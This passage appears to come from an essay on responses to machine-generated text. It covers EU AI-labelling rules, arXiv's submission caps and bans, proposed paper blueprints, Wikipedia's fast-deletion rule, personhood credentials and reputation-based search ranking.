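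Publishers can easily claim the exception, but authorities will find it hard to check whether they qualify. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must name the person responsible and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They don't have to record the review of each text, so an authority investigating an article may find no evidence that anybody read it. However, the law firm Paul Weiss advises that publishers need documented workflows and can't just assert that a review took place.

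Documented workflows would expose the worst abuses. If a website's two editors each work eight hours a day and the site publishes 500 articles in that time, they have less than two minutes for each article and can't be checking the facts. An inspector could establish this from staff numbers and publication dates, without using an AI detector.

The penalties may not deter small content farms. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A business with an annual turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000. That may be less than it would cost to have someone check its articles, though adding a label costs almost nothing.

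### Icons and wording

The Code also says that a label's main element should be the capital letters "AI", and that readers must be able to recognise the label at once without clicking on anything. On a text, it can go above the first line, near the headline or in the publication details at the beginning. Publishers may limit the label to the part that a model wrote or changed. A notice in the terms of use doesn't count, and one at the end of an article, like the label in the British experiment, would probably come too late. A label at the top could have a larger effect than that experiment found, because people would read the whole article with it in mind.

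The first draft of the Code required publishers to classify each text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". Freshfields notes that the final version dropped this classification. That made the rule easier to follow, because many texts fall somewhere in between. The optional EU icons still come in separate versions for generated and modified content, along with a basic "AI" icon. Signatories can use the basic icon without saying how much the model did.

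The Commission tested several icon designs in a number of EU countries. People noticed all of them, but versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research in which people took "manipulated" to mean that content was intentionally misleading, so "modified" was also a better choice than "manipulated".

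The tests covered whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icons, and how authentic they found the content. The Code reports no test of whether the icons helped anyone form more accurate beliefs. Readers can learn a text's origin from an icon and still be no better at judging its claims.

### Machine origin and accountability in one rule

The European labeling duty starts with whether a machine generated the text, as the pollution framing does. An inaccurate article on drug interactions needs a label if a machine generated it, but not if a content farm paid a person to write it, however little anyone checked it. The exception depends on accountability, as the environment framing would suggest. A newspaper can publish any amount of machine-generated text without labels if its editors check the substance and the paper takes responsibility for it.

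The exception makes the label more informative. In an earlier example with invented numbers, models wrote 80% of the reports from unreliable sources and 60% of those from reliable ones, so machine origin alone was weak evidence of unreliability. Suppose now that reliable sources properly review 90% of their machine-generated reports, unreliable sources review 10%, and everyone labels the rest. Out of 100 reports from each kind of source, 6 from reliable sources and 72 from unreliable ones would carry a label. A labelled report would have an 8% chance of coming from a reliable source, compared with 77% for an unlabelled one.

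These benefits depend on whether unreliable publishers obey the rule. If they label only a quarter of the reports they should, 18 of their reports carry a label and 82 don't. A labelled report still has only a 25% chance of coming from a reliable source, so the label remains a useful warning. But an unlabelled report now has a 53% chance of coming from a reliable source, hardly better than a guess. Readers who treated a missing label as a sign of quality would make the same mistake as people who trust headlines because they carry no warning.

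Readers would also have to know what the label means. The Code describes it as information about artificial origin, not trustworthiness, and the icons refer only to AI. They don't indicate that the publisher may not have had anyone check the text, which is the most useful thing a reader could infer from a legally required label. This inference becomes less reliable if careful publishers voluntarily label text they have reviewed, because readers can't distinguish those labels from the ones on unchecked text.

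## Measures that act on publishers and institutions instead of single texts

The EU's labelling duty depends partly on a text's origin, but some institutions have adopted rules that apply regardless of origin. For example, they limit how much one person may submit or stop paying for poor work.

The case for measures that act on publishers and institutions rests on the assumption that AI-generated text does harm mainly by weakening the cues readers use to judge texts and by overloading the people who check them. This assumption is best supported in science, where the evidence of overload is strongest. Whether institutions can repair the damage, and do so with fewer resources than the repair saves, depends on the measure.

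### Papers that are cheaper to check

Ma wants to make scientific papers easier to check, because plausible ones will remain easy to write. Ma argues that better AI won't be enough, because companies that sell fake papers can keep using unreliable models after reliable ones exist. Ma's second reason is that a better model lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to examine each one separately. That reason may not last, since a program that reliably found errors could check thousands of papers a day. But Ma cites tests in which current programs missed far too many significant errors to work as a filter.

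Reviewers can often form a first opinion of whether a paper is new and important from its abstract, but checking whether its evidence supports its claims takes much longer. The author knows what evidence and assumptions each claim rests on, but prose leaves much of this unstated, so every reviewer has to work it out again. Ma therefore proposes that authors supply a *blueprint* with the paper, a diagram whose boxes contain claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose arrows show what supports or contradicts what.

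Suppose a paper claims that a reading app improves children's test scores. Its blueprint would connect the claim to a trial with 400 children and to the assumption that both groups took the same test. A reviewer who doubts the assumption can attach an objection to it, and the author must answer the objection or mark the claim as less certain. Software can flag a claim that is marked as supported without any evidence attached, but it can't assess the quality of the evidence.

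The idea comes from mathematics, where a similar tool breaks a long proof into small steps that many people can work on separately. A program called Lean then checks each step. No program can certify the reading app trial this way, so a blueprint can only help people inspect it.

Blueprints work the same way whoever wrote the paper. The author does the extra work, and everyone who checks the paper should save time. If a blueprint takes ten hours to make and saves each careful reader two hours, three reviewers save only six hours in total. The blueprint saves time overall only if more than five people read the paper carefully, and many papers never have that many careful readers.

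Ma expects AI agents to do much of the work, which would make blueprints worthwhile for less-read papers. But the agents would also let people who produce fake papers make blueprints with almost no effort. Ma accepts that anyone can generate a plausible blueprint, and replies that contradictions are easier to find once the claims and their support are explicit. This is reasonable, but it means the proposal depends entirely on faster checking and won't make bad papers hard to produce again.

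Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers find more errors with a blueprint than without one. Ma lists this test as future work and acknowledges that journals might demand more from authors without reducing reviewers' workload. Blueprints may also work poorly for interpretive and ethnographic research.

### Limits on submissions

There is more evidence about submission rules because arXiv, the preprint site, has tightened its own four times in a year.

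| Date | Rule | Does arXiv need to know whether a model wrote the text? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science review articles and position papers must first pass peer review elsewhere | No |
| January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in their field | No |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked model output face a one-year ban | Yes, but only in obvious cases |
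| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration | No |

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced arXiv's rule that review articles must be peer-reviewed before they are submitted. arXiv was receiving hundreds of these articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the announcement as quoted by 404 Media. The rule uses the type of paper as a rough guide to quality, so it also delays good surveys. It saves time for arXiv's moderators but adds work for journals and conferences that were already short of reviewers.

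Some of the papers will appear elsewhere. Stanford Libraries told Stanford authors that they could post such papers in its repository and get a permanent identifier immediately. Authors without a repository like that lose more from the rule, even if their surveys are just as good.

The one-year ban is the only one of the four that depends on machine origin. arXiv lets authors use models if they disclose significant use, and holds them responsible for everything in their papers. According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This standard protects people who write in a style that detectors mistake for a model's. It also means the ban won't catch fluent papers with false claims or fabricated data, as The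 Next Web points out.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). But even a weakly enforced ban can work against people who offend repeatedly. Suppose moderators notice one offending paper in five. An author who submits a single offending paper will probably escape notice, but an author who submits one every month has a 7% chance of going a year without being caught. The ban would therefore remove the people who cause the most work. Richardson raises a more basic difficulty in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026). The stated mission of arXiv is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality.

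arXiv's monthly cap is the clearest example of an environment-level measure. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit unclear. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers. This could delay other people's papers for days or weeks.

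If that is right, a cap can help a lot. Suppose 950 people submit one paper each in a month and another 50 submit ten each. Those 50 people account for 34% of the 1,450 papers. With a cap of two papers each, they would account for 10% of 1,050 papers, and the moderators would have 28% fewer papers to read. But the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting, and people who mass-produce papers could do the same.

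arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was a record and 4% more than in September, although October is a day longer. Submissions had been growing by an average of about 3% a month for two years, so the cap made no obvious difference to the total. One month is little evidence, and the total may be the wrong measure, because the cap was meant to share moderators' time more fairly. Waiting times and the number of papers from the busiest submitters would be more useful measures.

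Avasthi (2026) objects that the monthly cap ties the pace of science to the hours arXiv's volunteers can spare, when someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards the cap, so one mistaken rejection can use up half of a careful researcher's monthly allowance. To write the objection, Avasthi complained to Claude, had it organise the complaints into a draft, and then revised the draft. A rule based on origin handles this kind of mixed authorship badly.

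With or without a cap, arXiv can check only as much as its volunteers have time for. The cap makes the most prolific authors wait, instead of delaying every paper or giving each one less attention. That seems fairer as long as most of their extra papers are poor. If many are good, arXiv would do better to give people with a good record a higher limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out new norms and improves its tools.

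### Disclosure rules and rewards

Most journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI. This spares editors from having to detect it, but it relies on authors to report something that may count against them. Ma cites a 2026 study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, whose title says that journals' AI policies "fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing". The surge would show that the policies failed only if they were meant to reduce AI use. A rule that made authors check their references could succeed even if all of them used a model, so the number of invented references would be a better measure of its success than the amount of AI use.

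Software projects have the same problem with reports of security flaws. Some projects pay for valid reports, and a model can write a plausible one in a minute. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced the end of its cash rewards because the project was receiving so many worthless reports. This removes the financial incentive to submit a report, whether a person or a model wrote it. It also means that honest researchers no longer earn anything for finding a real flaw.

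A refundable deposit would cost them less. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and a careless one has a 1% chance of being right. Sending the careless report then earns $10 on average, which is worthwhile if writing it takes a minute but not if it takes a day. If each report required a $20 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, the careless sender would lose almost $10 on average, while a researcher who is right half the time would still make $490 on average. However, some people with real findings can't afford a deposit or have no way to pay it.

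### Wikipedia's mixed approach

Wikipedia's editors do try to judge single texts by origin. The English edition bans chatbot text, and a rule from August 2025 also lets administrators immediately delete a new article if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output. These signs include sentences addressed to the person who prompted the model and references to works that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. Otherwise, deletion usually involves about a week of discussion.

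Fast deletion is formally an item-by-item measure, but it relies on signs of carelessness that volunteers can recognise without a detector. An invented reference, for example, is a good reason to distrust an article even if a person invented it.

The rule also depends on an environment that most of the web lacks. Wikipedia already required sources, kept a public history of every change, and had volunteers who checked new articles. Administrators can restore an article they deleted by mistake. An ordinary search engine could adopt the same list of signs, but it would have nobody to check each page and no public place to dispute the result.

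There is little evidence of how well the rules work. The drop in flagged contributions among Wiki Education's students is weak evidence about the effect of deletion, because the students had also received instruction. The policy probably works best against people who paste in a model's answer without reading it. Someone who reads the public list of signs can remove them from a text, though replacing an invented reference with a real and relevant one takes some of the work that the model was supposed to save. Most of the burden falls on volunteers, and Wikipedia can enforce its rules only while enough of them are willing to do so.

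### Vouching for people and publishers

Under labels for AI text, detectors and deletion rules, a text is acceptable until somebody finds a reason to flag it. *Positive certification* instead identifies some texts, publishers or people as trustworthy and gives everything else no special credit. Honest writers have a reason to take part, because certification may increase readers' goodwill toward them, while disclosing AI use can reduce it.

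The Authors Guild has run a "Human Authored" mark for books since 2025. Authors may use the mark after declaring that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar correction. The declaration is a promise by a named person and can't prove how anyone wrote the book. More intrusive methods couldn't prove it either. A recording of every keystroke would show that someone typed the words, but that person could have been copying a model's answer.

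Certificates also affect people who don't have one. Suppose there are 100 human-written and 100 machine-written books, and the mark appears on 60 of the human-written books and, dishonestly, on 10 of the machine-written ones. A marked book then has an 86% chance of being human-written, and an unmarked one 31%. If the mark didn't exist, readers would put the chance at 50% for any of the books, so the 40 human authors without it are worse off. Some of them may not have heard of it or may object to having to prove themselves.

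A digital signature can identify a text's publisher without establishing who or what wrote it. If a hospital signed its Somali-language vaccination advice, the hospital would be harder to impersonate, and readers would know whom to hold responsible for a bad translation. The hospital would have to manage its signing keys, and browser makers would have to display the result of the signature check clearly. Signatures would help least with unfamiliar publishers, because confirming a publisher's name doesn't tell readers whether to trust that publisher.

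In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that pages carry a signed record of their sources and of how closely people supervised the writing, on a four-level scale. They worry that AI agents will read machine-written pages and use them to write more, so that the web gradually loses touch with what people have established. Recording supervision is better than recording origin, because an accurate machine translation could get a high rating. But a content farm could claim the highest level, so someone would have to audit the claims.

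*Personhood credentials* certify people instead of texts. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it.
2. The applicant's device creates a secret key, and the issuer adds a matching public key to a list of valid ones.
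3. When the person joins a website, the device proves that it holds one of the keys on the list without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a *zero-knowledge proof*.
4. The device also creates a pseudonym for that website. The site can recognise the same person next time, but two sites can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one person.

These credentials would make per-person limits much harder to evade. A forum that allowed each member ten posts a day could enforce the limit even against someone who used software to open a thousand accounts. But the credentials don't show whether a person is honest or well informed, or how they wrote a particular post, because a certified person can still paste in a model's answer. People could also sell or lend their credentials, though each one would still allow only ten posts a day.

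The privacy protection depends on the system's design. An issuer has to check applicants' identities, so it holds sensitive data even if it can't track them across the web, and websites may ask for a name as well. People without identity documents could lose access altogether. The 2024 proposal recommends several competing issuers, which would reduce each issuer's power but let some people collect more than one credential. Requiring credentials is easier to justify for a public consultation that bots might flood than for a forum about television, which could do without them.

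### Ranking by reputation

Readers of a web page rarely know its publisher, so search engines and platforms have to assess publishers for them. They can check which sites link to a publisher, how often it has been wrong, and whether it corrects its mistakes.

Judging a source takes much less work than judging each of its texts. Suppose fact-checkers examine 50 random pages from a 10,000-page website and find serious errors in ten. The share of all its pages with serious errors is probably between about 10% and 33%, which is precise enough to rank the site below one with hardly any errors. Nobody has to read the other 9,950 pages or find out who wrote them. The method works less well for sites that publish many people's work, because a site with a low average error rate can still have a few very unreliable contributors.

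Google's spam policy has followed this approach since March 2024. It targets sites that publish many pages mainly to rank well rather than to help readers, whether people or machines write the pages. The following month, Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This suggests that a platform can greatly reduce such content without sorting texts by origin, though Google measured the reduction itself and didn't publish enough detail for others to check it.

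Some well-known websites have exploited their reputations by letting other companies publish product reviews and coupons under their names, because pages on a trusted domain rank higher in search results. Google prohibited this in 2024. Dutilh Novaes's warning that people will copy any useful cue therefore also applies to reputation, but borrowing a reputation is harder than copying a writing style. A publisher that lends out its name also risks damaging its own reputation.

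Ordinary readers may be able to help assess sources. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2019 that trust ratings from Americans, balanced by political party, correlated strongly (0.90) with those of professional fact-checkers across 60 news sources. Much of that agreement came from readers' distrust of sources they had never heard of. Distrusting unfamiliar sources is sensible when most of them are bad, but it puts good new ones at a disadvantage.

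### Newcomers, anonymous writers and established platforms

Most environment-level measures favour people who already have a reputation. A talented student outside the universities may not know an established arXiv author who could endorse a paper, and a new website has no record of accuracy. Giving newcomers a little exposure, and more as they prove reliable, would partly fix this. A search engine could show a new site to one user in a hundred and check a sample of its pages. Some readers would get worse results, and newcomers would still have to wait, but newcomers would have a way to build a reputation.

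Anonymous writers face a similar difficulty because they can't use their names to reassure readers. A nurse who reports dangerous conditions at a hospital needs to be believed without being identified. A newspaper can check the report and take responsibility for publishing it, as newspapers have long done for their sources. If no publisher will do this, a writer can build up a record under a lasting pseudonym. Rules that require a legal identity for every post would prevent this, and they would do little about paid writers who will put their names to anything.

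The effect on people writing in a second language depends on what a measure targets. Detectors and disclosure rules can penalise them for polishing their English with a model, while caps and fact checks are unaffected by such polishing. arXiv now requires papers in other languages to come with an English version. Slator reports that it accepts automated translations that are faithful to the original, although critics fear that the requirement will discourage scholarship in other languages. Translating with a model reduces the burden that the rule creates. An endorsement requirement does not help a writer who has good English but no contacts.

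Ranking and certification also give power to whoever runs them. A search engine can ruin a site's business by lowering the site's reputation rating, and the search engine may have commercial reasons to favour established publishers or its own services. Detection and labelling concentrate power too, so this risk is not a reason to prefer either kind of measure. Platforms could reduce the danger by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for a bad rating and letting someone independent hear appeals. However, detailed criteria make the system easier to game, and even a well-meaning institution may find that explaining its decisions is too much work. arXiv lets authors appeal against a rejection but gives them no feedback with the decision.

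### Epistemic autonomy

The philosopher Eve Kitsik raises a different kind of objection, that an improved environment might give people more true beliefs and still be bad for them if others design it without their involvement. She is concerned with *epistemic autonomy*, which means governing one's own beliefs. Someone who relies on experts is still autonomous if they choose carefully which ones to trust.

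Kitsik distinguishes three ways in which autonomy matters. People have a right not to have others shape their beliefs too much, even for their own good. Governing one's own beliefs well is also an ideal, part of living a good life, and a duty to the community, which suffers if its members believe things carelessly. An example from another philosopher, Daniella Meehan, shows that the right can be respected while the ideal and the duty are neglected. Harry's flatmate offers him a discount on a reliable newspaper and leaves neutral news programmes on the television. Harry is free to ignore both and may end up better informed, but he doesn't get better at choosing sources.

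A search engine that ranks sources by reputation is in a similar position to the flatmate, except that its users can't see what it is doing. Levy answers part of this worry by arguing that people usually take prominence as a recommendation, and that it is rational to consider a recommendation, so a good ranking gives them evidence and doesn't manipulate them. Kitsik thinks there is some truth in this, but a recommendation made without consultation or transparency could still be too controlling.

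Her own answer is *participatory environmentalism*, in which people discuss how to improve the environment that shapes their beliefs and change it together. Her main example is language. The words people hear affect what they notice and how they judge it, so they gain some control over their own reactions by debating, in pubs as well as newspapers, what a term such as "sexual harassment" should cover. People could debate "AI-generated" in the same way, and readers who have argued about whether it should cover a draft polished by AI will better understand what a label means.

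Kitsik doubts that the fully participatory model suits beliefs about climate change, and she accepts that experts may have to shape some parts of the environment from above. Checking advice on drug interactions is surely one of those parts. Readers could still help set a search engine's goals, such as how much exposure new sites should get, while pharmacists judge whether a page is accurate.

Most people have no time to discuss ranking rules, and those who do may be unrepresentative or have something to sell. Wikipedia's community writes and enforces its own rules, but only a small minority of readers ever edit. For people who don't take part, a more realistic form of control may be the ability to see why a source ranks highly and to switch to a different ranking.

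### Whether the approach could fail a test

Advice to "manage the environment" can sound untestable. Granata (2025), in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge*, recommends "epistemic stewardship", which includes transparency, traceable sources, calibrated trust, independent verification, inclusiveness and proportionate delegation to machines. It is hard to object to any of these, or to say what would show that they had failed. Granata calls for studies comparing different versions, but assumes from the start that institutions can still enforce disclosure and verification. arXiv, whose volunteers are overloaded, may not be able to.

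The charge is fair against such programmes, but not against specific measures. arXiv's cap will have failed if moderators still spend as much time on the same few submitters a year from now. Blueprints will have failed if reviewers who use them find no more errors per hour than reviewers who read only the paper. To test a reputation ranking, researchers could give two groups the same practical questions, such as how long cooked rice keeps, and have one group search with the ranking and the other without it. If the first group doesn't get more answers right, the ranking isn't working, even if it has pushed a lot of machine-generated text off the first page.
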